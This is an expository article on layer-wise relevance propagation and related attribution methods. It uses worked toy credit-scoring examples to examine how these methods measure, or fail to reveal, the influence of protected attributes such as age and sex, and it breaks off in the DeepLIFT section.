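# Layer-wise attribution in neural networks and the influence of protected attributes

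## Neural networks, attributions and protected attributes

An artificial neural network is a program that turns a list of numbers into one or more numbers, using a large set of adjustable constants. Such programs can score loan applicants, read chest X-rays or sort job applications. A training procedure adjusts the constants until the outputs match past examples, and the resulting network is usually too large for anyone to follow a decision by reading it. Attribution methods respond to this difficulty by giving each input feature (an applicant's income, a pixel, a word) a number for its share in one of the network's outputs. Layer-wise methods compute these shares by working back from the output through the network one layer at a time. The best known of them, layer-wise relevance propagation, dates from 2015.

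An obvious use for attributions is to check whether a decision depended on something it should not have, such as the applicant's sex or age. This has become somewhat more urgent because European rules now expect providers of high-risk AI systems to look for bias and correct it. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) complain in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* that the rules do not define how providers should do so. Before anyone can offer an attribution as part of the answer, they need to establish what it measures, since "depended on" can mean several different things.

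### A network small enough to work by hand

A neural network consists of simple units, called neurons, arranged in successive layers. Each neuron performs a small computation on the values from the layer before it. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) describes this computation as typically a weighted sum followed by a nonlinear function. Each connection between two neurons has a weight, an adjustable constant that multiplies the value passing along it. A neuron's output is called its activation. Layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers because their values are neither given by the user nor returned as a result.

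Grau, Nápoles and colleagues (2021), in *Forward Composition Propagation for Explainable Neural Reasoning*, work through an example with two inputs and one hidden layer of three neurons. Its input values are 0.5 and 0.8. Call the first input "age" and the second "income", each on a scale from 0 to 1, and suppose that a higher output means a better credit risk. The labels are only illustrative, and nothing about real borrowers follows from the weights. (The original has a second output neuron, which plays no part here.)

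The hidden neurons apply the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. It equals 0.5 at z = 0 and flattens out at both ends. This network doesn't add a bias term, the constant that many networks add to each weighted sum. The first hidden neuron receives −0.01 × 0.5 from age and 0.4 × 0.8 from income, a total of 0.315, so its activation is σ(0.315) ≈ 0.58. The other two hidden neurons work the same way.

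| Hidden neuron | Weight from age | Weight from income | Hidden input | Activation | Weight to output | Activation × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.01 | 0.4 | 0.315 | 0.58 | 0.7 | 0.4047 |
| 2 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.07 | 0.52 | −0.2 | −0.1035 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.3 | 0.2120 |

The last column, which uses the unrounded activations, adds up to 0.513. This is the output score, or logit, which a network computes for a class before turning it into a probability. Applying another sigmoid would give a probability of about 0.63. A network that sorts inputs into several classes has one score for each class, and each attribution concerns one of these scores. The computation from inputs to score is called the forward pass.

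Even in this small network, age affects the score by more than one route. Age adds 0.4 to the input of the third hidden neuron, which raises the score. It also adds 0.15 to the input of the second, which lowers the score because that neuron's outgoing weight is negative. Age has almost no effect through the first neuron. A large network has millions of such routes, some of which cancel each other out.

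### Sensitivity and contribution

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives the usual formal definition of an attribution method. For an input x with N features and a chosen output neuron, the method returns N numbers, each giving one feature's contribution to that neuron's output. Positive numbers mark features that supported the output, and negative numbers mark features that worked against it. The definition does not specify how to measure a contribution, and people have proposed two rather different quantities as the "importance" of a feature.

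Sensitivity is the rate at which the output changes when a feature changes slightly and everything else is held fixed, which is the partial derivative of the output with respect to that feature. Contribution is the amount of the output that the feature accounts for. Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference with an investor whose capital after ten years will be 1.05 times the sum in one investment plus 10 times the sum in another. The sensitivities are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar should go into the second investment. If the investor put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, however, the first accounts for $105,000 of the final $115,000 and the second for only $10,000. The second investment ranks first by sensitivity and the first ranks first by contribution, and both rankings are correct.

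The investor's case is a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, point out that in such a model sensitivity analysis returns only the weight (its size or its square), whereas a contribution is the weight times the feature's value. A feature with a large weight that is absent from the input, and so has a value of zero, has high sensitivity but no contribution. Montavon and colleagues make the same point about a network that detects cars in photographs. Sensitivity analysis identifies what would make the picture more or less like a car, not what makes it look like a car.

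In the example network, the sensitivity of the output score is 0.033 to age and 0.111 to income. The figure for age is the sum of about −0.002 through the first hidden neuron, −0.015 through the second and 0.050 through the third. Contributions are harder to calculate because, with the sigmoid, an input's effect is no longer simply proportional to its weight. If both inputs were zero, each hidden neuron would still have an activation of 0.5 and the score would be 0.4, which could be attributed to age, to income or to neither. Methods differ in the propagation rules they use to divide a score among neurons, and in the reference value, if any, they compare a feature with. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the main families of methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude that every attribution method relies on such assumptions.

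Sensitivity can be a badly misleading measure of contribution. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) describes a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its single input grows and then stays flat. Where the function is flat, its derivative is zero, so a sensitivity score gives the input no importance, even though the input alone raised the output from 0 to 1. Sigmoid neurons are nearly flat at both ends, so the problem is not limited to contrived functions.

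Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, trained a network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, a set of three equations that meteorologists use as a standard example of chaos. Because the equations are known, the researchers could derive the correct sensitivities and contributions and compare the network's with them. They found that the families of methods measured different things and did not converge on one true explanation. They also found that the network's sensitivities and attributions could differ most from the physical ones in the regions where it forecast best. A three-variable system is very different from a credit file, but the result shows that a model can forecast accurately even when its sensitivities and attributions are wrong.

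Ancona and colleagues call sensitivities "local" attributions and contributions "global" ones. Most other writers, including Higgs and colleagues, however, use "local" for an explanation of a single output and "global" for a description of the whole model. The attributions discussed below are explanations of single outputs.

### Protected attributes and proxies

A protected attribute is a personal characteristic on which law or policy restricts unequal treatment. Grau and colleagues list race or ethnic origin, gender, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. A table of applicants may have a column for the attribute, as it does for "age" in the example network, but often the developers have deleted the attribute or never collected it.

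Leaving a protected attribute out of the inputs does little to rule out its influence, because other columns may be proxies, which are features that carry information about the attribute, alone or together with others. Ceccon and colleagues note that a single feature, such as the name on a résumé, can reveal gender, as can a combination of features, such as a browsing history.

Lawyers make a related distinction between direct and indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination is treating someone less favourably because of a protected attribute. Indirect discrimination is applying a rule that looks neutral but puts people with that attribute at a particular disadvantage, without sufficient justification. A lender discriminates directly if it marks down applicants for being under 25, and may discriminate indirectly if it requires ten years of credit history, which hardly anyone under 25 can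 have. The details vary between countries, and American law has a doctrine close to indirect discrimination called disparate impact.

### The flip test

The most natural way to check a model for direct dependence on a protected attribute is the flip test, which changes the attribute in an input, keeps every other feature the same, and records how the output changes. *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms* (2025) writes the condition for passing as f(X, A = 1) − f(X, A = 0) = 0, where f is the model's prediction, A is racial group and X is all the other features. *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* (2025) gives the example of a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The model predicts "no" for a 23-year-old, but "yes" when the age is changed to 33 and the codes for relationship, type of employer and occupation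 stay the same.

We can apply this test to the example network, with a lender who approves every applicant scoring above 0.5. The applicant scores 0.513 and gets the loan. Raising age from 0.5 to 1, the top of its scale, increases the score to 0.528, so the applicant still gets the loan. Lowering age to 0 reduces the score to 0.495, and the lender refuses the loan. For an attribute with more than two values, the result therefore depends on which value the tester substitutes. A tester who looks only at decisions will also miss changes in the score that don't cross the threshold.

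Researchers usually repeat the test over many inputs and count how often the prediction changes. *Adaptive Fairness Improvement Based on Causality Analysis* (2022) defines a causal discrimination score as the fraction of inputs whose predicted label changes when only protected attributes change. The recidivism paper instead applies McNemar's test, a statistical test for paired results, to see whether changes from a positive to a negative prediction are as common as changes the other way. This detects bias against one group, but a model could pass while changing many predictions equally in both directions. The causal discrimination score would reveal those changes, but not which group they favoured.

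Images have no column to edit, so *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) used an image-editing model to alter the length of people's hair in photographs and then measured how often a classifier's prediction changed. The result of such a test depends on the editing as well as the classifier, since an edit that disturbs something else in the picture can also change the prediction.

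A flip also produces some odd people. Someone whose age goes from 23 to 60 while their two years of work experience stay put is possible, but not typical of anybody. Counterfactual fairness is a stricter idea that tries to deal with this. As *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (2026) sets it out, the tester changes the protected attribute and then recalculates the other features as they would have been for that different person, before comparing predictions. The recalculation needs a causal model of how the attribute affects everything else, and two testers with different causal models may reach different verdicts on the same network. The plain flip test needs no such model, which is its great convenience, and for the same reason it cannot register any influence that runs through the other features. (The tool that *FlipTest* (2019) introduces is something else again, in spite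 of its name: it uses a mathematical matching technique, optimal transport, to pair members of one group with counterparts in another.)

### Comparing groups

Everything so far concerns one person at a time. A group disparity is a difference between groups in outcomes or error rates, so measuring it requires decisions from across a population. *Towards Explainability for AI Fairness*, by Zhou, Chen and Holzinger, defines two common measures. The demographic parity difference (also called the "statistical parity difference") is the rate of favourable outcomes in the disadvantaged group minus the rate in the advantaged group. The equal opportunity difference is the same subtraction for true positive rates. The true positive rate is the share of actual positives that the model classifies as positive, such as the share of borrowers who would repay that a lender's model approves.

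The following counts are invented.

| | Older applicants | Younger applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would repay | 70 | 50 |
| Would repay and approved | 63 | 45 |
| Would not repay but approved | 7 | 5 |
| Approval rate | 70% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 63/70 = 90% | 45/50 = 90% |

Younger applicants' approval rate is 20 percentage points lower (a demographic parity difference of −20 points), but the equal opportunity difference is zero because applicants who will repay are approved at the same rate in both groups. The lender could close the gap in approvals by accepting 20 more younger applicants, but to keep the true positive rates equal, all 20 would have to be people who will not repay.

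This conflict comes from the difference in repayment between the groups, and such differences occur in real data. In German Credit, a set of 1,000 loan records that researchers often use for fairness experiments, Ceccon and colleagues report that 73% of applicants over 25 are labelled "good risk", compared with 58% of those aged 25 or less. A model that predicted every label correctly would have an equal opportunity difference of zero and a demographic parity difference of −15 points. Equal opportunity is not necessarily the better measure, because it takes the recorded labels as the truth, and labels may be skewed against a group. Arrest records, one of Ceccon and colleagues' examples, reflect where the police patrol as well as who commits crimes.

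### Three questions to keep apart

Someone who asks whether a network's decision depended on age may want to know any of three things. The first is how the network used age to compute the score, including the routes by which age entered and the weight it had, which attribution aims to show. The second is whether the decision would have been different at another age, which a flip test measures. The third is how older and younger people fare under the model, which can only be measured by counting outcomes over many decisions.

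An answer to one of these questions does not answer the others. Sarpong and Commey warn against reading an attribution as the effect of changing a feature, a reading that is valid only under assumptions that authors rarely state and data even more rarely meet. This error can make a model look fairer than it is. *Saliency Cards* (2022), a framework for documenting explanation methods, notes that a method that does not track how the model responds to changed inputs may mark a sensitive feature as unimportant even when the decision is counterfactually unfair.

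Flip tests and group comparisons can also disagree. If a network has no input for age, a flip test has nothing to change, but the network may still refuse younger people far more often through proxies. This difference can matter in court. *FlipTest* observes that neither disparate impact in the United States nor indirect discrimination in the United Kingdom requires a causal link to the protected status. Conversely, decisions can satisfy a group comparison but fail a flip test. Suppose a lender approves only older applicants in one town and only younger applicants in another, and each age group is split evenly between the two towns. Half of each group gets a loan, so demographic parity holds exactly, but changing any applicant's age group would reverse the decision.

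## How relevance is passed back from the output to the inputs

In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2015), Bach, Binder and colleagues introduced layer-wise relevance propagation for image classifiers, where the features are pixels. The method works on a network that has already been trained.

### The backward pass

A forward pass first records the activation of every neuron. The method then sets the output neuron's relevance equal to its score. It divides this relevance among the neurons in the layer below and repeats the division layer by layer until it reaches the input features. The relevance of a neuron that feeds several others is the sum of the shares it receives from them.

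The basic rule makes the shares proportional to activation times weight. Write aᵢ for the activation of neuron i (or the value of input i), wᵢⱼ for the weight from i to j, and zⱼ for the net input of neuron j, which is the total it receives before applying its activation function. If neuron j has relevance Rⱼ, then neuron i gets

(aᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ.

Each neuron receives relevance in proportion to its contribution to the net input, so a neuron that supplied half of the net input receives half of the relevance. If a neuron's contribution has the opposite sign to the net input, its share is negative, and the relevance changes sign as it is passed back.

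In a network without bias terms, the shares at each neuron add up to 1, so no relevance is lost or created between layers. The relevance in each layer, including the input features, therefore adds up to the output score, a property called conservation. Samek, Arras and colleagues report in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks* that the whole process takes about as much computation as one backward pass, and that a graphics processor can produce hundreds of explanations per second.

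### The example network with ReLU neurons

Most work on relevance propagation assumes that neurons use the rectified linear unit (ReLU) instead of the sigmoid as their activation function. The ReLU leaves positive net inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If the three hidden neurons of the credit example are ReLUs with the same weights as before, the applicant with an age of 0.5 and an income of 0.8 produces activations of 0.315, 0.07 and 0.88. The score is then 0.7 × 0.315 − 0.2 × 0.07 + 0.3 × 0.88 = 0.4705.

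Those three products are the relevances of the hidden neurons. The basic rule divides each of them between age and income as follows.

| Hidden neuron | Relevance | Age's share | Income's share | To age | To income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2205 | −1.6% | 101.6% | −0.0035 | 0.2240 |
| 2 | −0.0140 | 214.3% | −114.3% | −0.0300 | 0.0160 |
| 3 | 0.2640 | 45.5% | 54.5% | 0.1200 | 0.1440 |
| Total | 0.4705 | | | 0.0865 | 0.3840 |

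Age gets about 0.087 and income 0.384, which together make up the score of 0.471.

A much simpler calculation gives the same figures. The slope, or gradient, of this score is 0.173 with respect to age and 0.48 with respect to income. Multiplying each gradient by the input's value gives 0.173 × 0.5 = 0.0865 and 0.48 × 0.8 = 0.384. The results match because an active ReLU neuron's activation equals its net input, so when the rule divides by the net input, it cancels the activation and leaves only the weights. To find the relevance that reaches an input, we can therefore multiply the weights along each active route from that input to the output, add up these products, which gives the gradient, and multiply the sum by the input's value. Gibaru and Nyiri (2026), in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, prove this equality for networks of ReLU and max-pooling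 neurons (a max-pooling neuron outputs the largest of its inputs), counting each bias as an extra input.

On such a network, the basic rule therefore adds no information beyond the gradient and the input values, and it has the gradient's limits. If the applicant's age were 0, the score would fall by 0.103, more than the 0.087 that the rule assigns to age, because the second hidden neuron would switch off as age fell from 0.5 to 0. The gradient at 0.5 does not reflect that change.

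### The same network with sigmoid neurons

With the original sigmoid neurons, the net inputs are the same and so are the percentages. Only the relevances that they divide are different.

| Hidden neuron | Relevance | To age | To income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4047 | −0.0064 | 0.4111 |
| 2 | −0.1035 | −0.2218 | 0.1183 |
| 3 | 0.2120 | 0.0964 | 0.1157 |
| Total | 0.5132 | −0.1318 | 0.6450 |

Conservation still holds, since −0.132 and 0.645 add up to the score of 0.513. But the negative result for age is wrong on any ordinary reading, because it suggests that the applicant's age lowered the score, while the flip test showed that a higher age raises it.

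The second hidden neuron causes the problem. Bach and colleagues recommend the basic rule for activation functions that equal zero at zero, such as the ReLU and the hyperbolic tangent, but a sigmoid equals 0.5 there. This neuron would have a relevance of −0.1 even if it received no input, and that accounts for nearly all of its −0.1035. The rule still divides the whole amount according to each input's share of a net input of just 0.07, the sum of +0.15 from age and −0.08 from income. Age therefore gets a share of 214% and income −114%. Such shares do little harm in the ReLU network, where a neuron with a small net input also has little relevance to divide.

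Closer to the point of exact cancellation, the relevances become absurd. For an applicant with an income of 0.8, raising the age from 0.26 to 0.27 changes the relevance of age from about +4.0 to about −8.0, while the score changes by less than 0.001. Bach and colleagues acknowledge that the relevances are unbounded as the net input shrinks.

### The epsilon, alpha-beta and gamma rules

Several other propagation rules exist, partly to deal with this instability. In the table below, a raised plus sign means that negative numbers are replaced with zero, and a raised minus sign means that positive numbers are replaced with zero. The sums run over everything that feeds neuron j.

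| Rule | Share of neuron j's relevance that goes to neuron i |
|---|---|
| Basic | aᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ |
| Epsilon | aᵢwᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε), or zⱼ − ε if zⱼ is negative |
| Alpha-beta | α(aᵢwᵢⱼ)⁺ / Σₖ(aₖwₖⱼ)⁺ − β(aᵢwᵢⱼ)⁻ / Σₖ(aₖwₖⱼ)⁻, where α − β = 1 |
| Gamma | aᵢ(wᵢⱼ + γwᵢⱼ⁺) / Σₖ aₖ(wₖⱼ + γwₖⱼ⁺) |

The epsilon rule adds a small constant, ε, to the size of the denominator to keep it away from zero. This makes some relevance vanish at every neuron, and all of it vanishes if ε is very large. Neurons whose inputs nearly cancel lose the most, which tends to make an explanation cleaner by removing weak and contradictory evidence. Sarpong and Commey note that with a small ε, the results stay close to gradient times input on ReLU networks without biases.

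In the sigmoid network, the epsilon rule limits the second neuron's relevance but does not establish whether age helped or hurt the applicant. Applying the rule at both steps gives age a relevance of −0.008 with ε = 0.1 and +0.012 with ε = 0.2. The sign therefore depends on a constant that is there for numerical stability.

The alpha-beta rule handles positive and negative contributions separately, so that they cannot cancel in the denominator. Positive contributions share α times the neuron's relevance, and negative contributions share −β times it. (Bach and colleagues write the rule with a plus sign and require α + β = 1, which is equivalent with the sign of β reversed.) With α = 1 and β = 0, only positive contributions count, and every input gets relevance of the same sign as the score. The explanation then cannot show that a feature worked against the outcome, for example that a woman's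 sex lowered her credit score.

The gamma rule is a compromise between the basic rule and the alpha-beta rule with α = 1 and β = 0. It multiplies the positive weights by 1 + γ and leaves the negative ones unchanged, so negative evidence still counts but has less influence. It equals the basic rule at γ = 0 and approaches the alpha-beta rule as γ grows.

Applying each rule at both steps of the ReLU network gives these results for the same applicant and the same score of 0.471.

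| Rule | Age | Income | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.087 | 0.384 | 0.471 |
| Epsilon, ε = 0.1 | 0.076 | 0.252 | 0.329 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | 0.107 | 0.363 | 0.471 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 1, β = 0 | 0.117 | 0.354 | 0.471 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | −0.903 | 1.886 | 0.983 |
| The same, corrected | −1.136 | 1.607 | 0.471 |

The total is 0.983 because the alpha-beta rule conserves relevance only if every neuron has both positive and negative contributions. Gibaru and Nyiri observe that the literature leaves this assumption implicit. The third hidden neuron has only positive contributions, so with α = 2 it passes down twice the relevance it received, with no negative contribution to offset the surplus. Gibaru and Nyiri correct this by giving such a neuron's positive contributions exactly the relevance it received, which produces the last row.

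### What conservation leaves open

Age raised the score in this network too, but the corrected alpha-beta rule assigns it a large negative relevance, even though the rule conserves the score exactly. One cause is the first hidden neuron, where age contributes −0.005 and income contributes +0.32. Age is the only negative contributor there, so it receives the entire negative portion of the neuron's relevance, −0.428, however small its contribution.

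Samek and colleagues reported in 2016 that α = 2 and β = 1 give "nice-looking and sharp heatmaps" and work well for a wide range of networks. Each neuron in an image network has many inputs, so a lone negative contribution is presumably rare, but it is probably more common when the input is a table with only a few columns. A heatmap's appearance is also not evidence of how a credit model used someone's age.

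Conservation fixes the sum of the relevances but not how it is divided. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this with two deliberately useless methods. One spreads the score evenly over all pixels, and the other gives all of it to the first pixel in the image. Both conserve the score and produce no negative relevances. In the credit example, the first would give age and income 0.235 each, and the second would give age 0.471 and income 0, whatever weights produced this score.

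Bach and colleagues introduced layer-wise relevance propagation as a set of constraints that many different algorithms can satisfy, and they warned that satisfying them does not make a decomposition meaningful. An auditor who finds that the relevances add up to the score therefore still has to examine the propagation rule to judge whether age's share is justified.

### Bias terms

Real networks usually have biases, which contribute to a neuron's net input without coming from any feature. Under the basic rule, a neuron with net input zⱼ and bias bⱼ passes relevance of Rⱼ × (1 − bⱼ/zⱼ) back to its inputs. Suppose two inputs contribute 0.4 each and the bias is 0.2. The inputs then get 80% of the relevance, and the bias absorbs the rest. If the bias is −0.2 instead, the inputs get 133%, because the bias adds relevance.

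One way to account for the bias's relevance is to treat the bias as an extra input with a constant value of 1 and report its relevance alongside the features'. Another is to spread that relevance over the neuron's inputs, which Bach and colleagues allow. The features' relevance then adds up to the correct total again, but some of it comes from the bias rather than from any feature.

The biases can absorb a large share of the score, and a heatmap that shows only the pixels doesn't show how much. Gibaru and Nyiri applied the rules to 200 photographs with VGG-16, a standard image classifier with 16 layers of weights. Under the basic rule, the biases absorbed 92% of the score on average, and about half of the relevance in the pixels was negative, so most of it cancelled out. With α = 1 and β = 0, the biases absorbed 16%.

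### Why different layers get different rules

In a deep network, the gradient can change erratically between almost identical inputs, an effect called shattered gradients. Because the basic rule follows the gradient, its explanations become noisier as the network gets deeper. When Gibaru and Nyiri added imperceptible noise to their photographs, the basic rule's heatmaps changed by 1.5%, compared with about 0.1% or less for the other rules. The basic rule's heatmaps were also barely better than random ones at identifying the image patches that lowered the score when blurred.

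Practitioners therefore combine rules. Samek and colleagues advise keeping the basic rule for very simple functions, such as the last layers before the output. They recommend the epsilon rule for fully connected layers, which usually sit near the output and connect every neuron to the whole layer below. For the convolutional layers further down, which scan an image with small filters, they recommend the gamma rule or the alpha-beta rule with α = 1 and β = 0. They argue that the effect of a single pixel is hard to isolate in these layers, and that favouring positive contributions lets the rules assign relevance to groups of pixels.

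The gamma and alpha-beta rules assume a layer's inputs are positive, which is true after a ReLU but often not for raw data. Samek and colleagues list two rules for the first layer. The w² rule makes the shares proportional to the squared weights and ignores the input's value. The zᴮ rule, meant for pixels, measures each input from its lowest or highest possible value, depending on the sign of the weight.

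Some components need additional rules. A recurrent network, which reads a sequence one step at a time, often multiplies a signal by a "gate" between 0 and 1. Activation times weight doesn't determine how to divide relevance between the signal and the gate. Researchers have tried splitting it equally, splitting it in proportion to the two activations, and giving all of it to the signal. Giving it all to the signal worked best in the comparisons that Samek and colleagues cite. The attention layers of transformers raise a similar problem and have their own rules.

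The analyst has to choose which rules to use, and a small change can matter. Higgs and colleagues first used the epsilon rule throughout their weather-style forecasting network, and the resulting relevances had a correlation of 0.95 with gradient times input. When they replaced it with α = 1 and β = 0 in the second-to-last layer only, the correlation fell to 0.68. Samek and colleagues suggest trying combinations of rules when there is an objective measure of explanation quality to choose them by. Such a measure seldom exists for the influence of a protected attribute, so an analyst who tries several combinations could, even unintentionally, settle on the one that makes a model look fair.

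### Deep Taylor decomposition

Bach and colleagues chose their rules largely by intuition. Deep Taylor decomposition is an attempt to derive them from calculus instead.

A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function near a chosen point by using its value and its slopes at that point. If r is the point and f(r) = 0, the expansion is

f(x) ≈ Σᵢ (slope of f in direction i at r) × (xᵢ − rᵢ).

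Each term of the sum belongs to one feature and can serve as that feature's relevance. Montavon and colleagues call r, which acts as a reference value, the root point. For a network that detects buildings, they describe a good root point as the input photograph with only the building blurred, so that the two pictures differ only in the building.

Applying the expansion to a whole network at once works badly. A network with thousands of inputs has many root points, most of them unlike any real input, and shattered gradients make the slopes unreliable. The approximation also misses joint effects. For f(x, y) = x × y, both slopes are zero at the origin, so expanding there gives neither feature any relevance, although together they determine the output.

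Deep Taylor decomposition expands one neuron at a time. It assumes that a neuron's relevance equals its activation times a roughly constant factor. While a ReLU neuron is active, its activation is linear in its inputs, so the expansion is exact and each input receives (aᵢ − rᵢ) × wᵢⱼ times that factor. The only remaining choice is the root point r, which determines the propagation rule.

The second hidden neuron of the ReLU network shows how the choice of root point changes the attribution. Its activation is 0.07, the sum of +0.15 from age and −0.08 from income. The basic rule corresponds to a root point at the origin, an imaginary applicant with an age of 0 and an income of 0, and it credits age with 0.15 and income with −0.08. The alpha-beta rule with α = 1 and β = 0 corresponds to a root point found by reducing only the positive contributors until the neuron's activation reaches zero.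 This point is an applicant with the same income and an age of 0.267, and the rule credits age with the entire 0.07 and income with nothing. The epsilon rule's root point lies a little way from the origin, towards the real applicant. Samek and colleagues regard closeness to the actual data as the main advantage of the epsilon and gamma rules over the basic rule.

So every rule compares each neuron's input with an imaginary one, the root point, which users of the software never have to examine. The derivation is valuable because it makes these comparisons explicit, but it is less successful at justifying the rules. *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2022) proves that the root points must lie in the same linear region as the input, which is the set of inputs that activate the same ReLUs. If the root points stay fixed under small changes to a layer's input, the resulting relevances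 have a form similar to gradient times input. If they are allowed to vary with the input, the framework can justify virtually any explanation. The theory therefore cannot establish which rule is right without a separate reason for using particular root points.

The same study finds that deep Taylor decomposition does not extend easily to analytic activation functions, a family of smooth functions that includes the sigmoid. Explanations of a network like the one in the original credit example therefore cannot rely on the decomposition for support.

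### Relevance as a transport problem

Gibaru and Nyiri published a different foundation in November 2026. They treat relevance as a flow along the network's connections, like electric current in a circuit, and require that as much flows out of each hidden neuron as flows in. Many flows meet this requirement, so they look for the one whose division at each neuron is closest to a reference taken from the forward pass. They measure closeness by relative entropy, a standard measure of how much one set of proportions differs from another. Such problems belong to entropic optimal transport, the mathematics of moving a quantity from one place to another while staying near a preferred plan.

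They prove that the solution is unique and that the familiar rules are special cases. If the reference consists of the signed contributions aᵢwᵢⱼ, the solution is the basic rule. If it consists of only the positive contributions, the solution is the alpha-beta rule with α = 1 and β = 0. Other values of α and β correspond to a weighted mixture of positive and negative contributions. While working this out, they identified the neurons where the usual formula fails to conserve relevance.

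The smallest possible difference from the reference is always zero here, so each rule is optimal because it reproduces its own reference exactly. Calling a rule the solution of an optimisation problem therefore makes it sound better founded than it is. Gibaru and Nyiri state that the theorem neither determines which reference to use nor guarantees a faithful explanation.

One new rule the framework suggests, Sinkhorn relevance propagation, compares the flow with the reference at each connection across the whole network, instead of one neuron at a time. Suppose a network has one input and two hidden neurons, which receive 1 each and contribute 4 and 1 to a score of 5. The existing rules send 4 units of relevance through the first hidden neuron, based only on the last layer. The Sinkhorn rule balances both layers and sends 3.33. However, the rule has the defect that its result depends on the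 scale of intermediate values. Multiplying the first hidden neuron's activation by 9 and dividing its outgoing weight by 9 leaves every output of the network unchanged, but the Sinkhorn rule now sends 4.29 units through that neuron. Two networks whose scores match for every applicant could therefore get different explanations.

### Inputs with the value zero

The basic, epsilon, gamma and alpha-beta rules all multiply by the input's value, so an input of 0 always gets a relevance of 0. For protected attributes, this property matters more than any of the refinements. Gibaru and Nyiri's framework has the same property built in.

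In the flip test on the sigmoid network, lowering the applicant's age to 0 was enough to make the lender refuse the loan, but the relevance of age in that refusal is exactly zero.

The basic rule gives an input of 0 no relevance, which affects binary attributes most because data files commonly record them as 0 and 1. Consider a lender whose model is 0.6 × income − 0.3 × woman, where "woman" is 1 for women and 0 for men. If a man and a woman both have an income of 0.8, he scores 0.48 and she scores 0.18. A flip test, which changes only the recorded sex, finds a difference of 0.30 for either of them. The basic rule gives sex a relevance of −0.30 for the woman but zero for the man, even though his score is higher because of his sex.

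Now suppose the data file has a column for "man" instead. The model 0.6 × income + 0.3 × man − 0.3 gives everyone the same score as before, but the relevances change places.

| Propagation rule and column | Relevance of the man's sex | Relevance of the woman's sex |
|---|---|---|
| Basic rule, column "woman" | 0 | −0.30 |
| Basic rule, column "man" | +0.30 | 0 |
| w² rule, column "woman" | +0.096 | +0.036 |
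| zᴮ rule, column "woman" | +0.185 | 0 |

In the second row, the woman's penalty of 0.30 has moved into the bias, so an explanation that lists only features will not show it. The special rules for the first layer do not fix this. The w² rule gives both people a positive relevance, although being a woman lowered the woman's score. Even with the original column, the zᴮ rule gives the woman a relevance of zero instead of the man, because it measures a feature with a negative weight from its highest value.

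Samek and colleagues describe explanations as a direct way to check that a model does not base its predictions on features such as age or social status. With these rules, a relevance of zero cannot establish that, because an attribute can receive zero relevance either when the network does not use it or when the person belongs to the group coded as 0. The average relevance of sex over all applicants therefore also depends on how many of them are in the group coded as 0.

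With separate columns for men and women, neither group's relevance is automatically zero, but the relevances are still arbitrary. Weights of −0.3 for women and 0 for men produce the same scores as weights of −0.15 and +0.15 with the bias lowered by 0.15, yet the relevances differ. It is also common to standardise each column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Higgs and colleagues point out that zero then stands for the average applicant, so both groups get a nonzero relevance. But if 90% of the lender's applicants are men, the man's sex has a relevance of +0.03 and the woman's a relevance of −0.27, because a woman is nine times as far from the average applicant as a man is.

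## Measuring a contribution against a reference value

The basic rule gave a man's sex no relevance when the data file recorded men as 0, because it in effect compares every input with zero. Other methods let the user supply the reference, a second complete input such as another applicant, and divide the difference between the two outputs among the features. DeepLIFT does this layer by layer. Integrated gradients and Shapley values are not layer-wise methods, because they treat the network as a single function, but they are useful for comparison with methods that are.

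In the credit network with sigmoid neurons, the applicant with an age of 0.5 and an income of 0.8 scores 0.513. An applicant with an age and income of 0 scores 0.4. If the second applicant is the reference, the difference to divide between age and income is 0.113.

### DeepLIFT

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) introduced DeepLIFT ("Deep Learning Important FeaTures"). The method runs the network on the input and the reference and records how much each neuron's activation differs between the two runs. It then works back from the output, dividing up these differences instead of the activations. The contributions add up to the difference between the two outputs, which Shrikumar and colleagues call "summation-to-delta".

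The change in a weighted sum is easy to divide among its inputs, since each input contributes its weight times its change from the reference. For the activation function, the usual choice is the rescale rule, which divides the change in a neuron's activation by the change in its net input and uses the result, called a multiplier, as if it were the function's slope. An input's contribution per unit of change is the product of the weights and multipliers along each route to the output, summed over all routes.

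| Hidden neuron | Change in net input | Change in activation | Multiplier | To age | To income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.315 | 0.0781 | 0.248 | −0.0009 | 0.0555 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.0175 | 0.250 | −0.0075 | 0.0040 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.2068 | 0.235 | 0.0282 | 0.0338 |
| Total (from unrounded figures) | | | | 0.0198 | 0.0934 |

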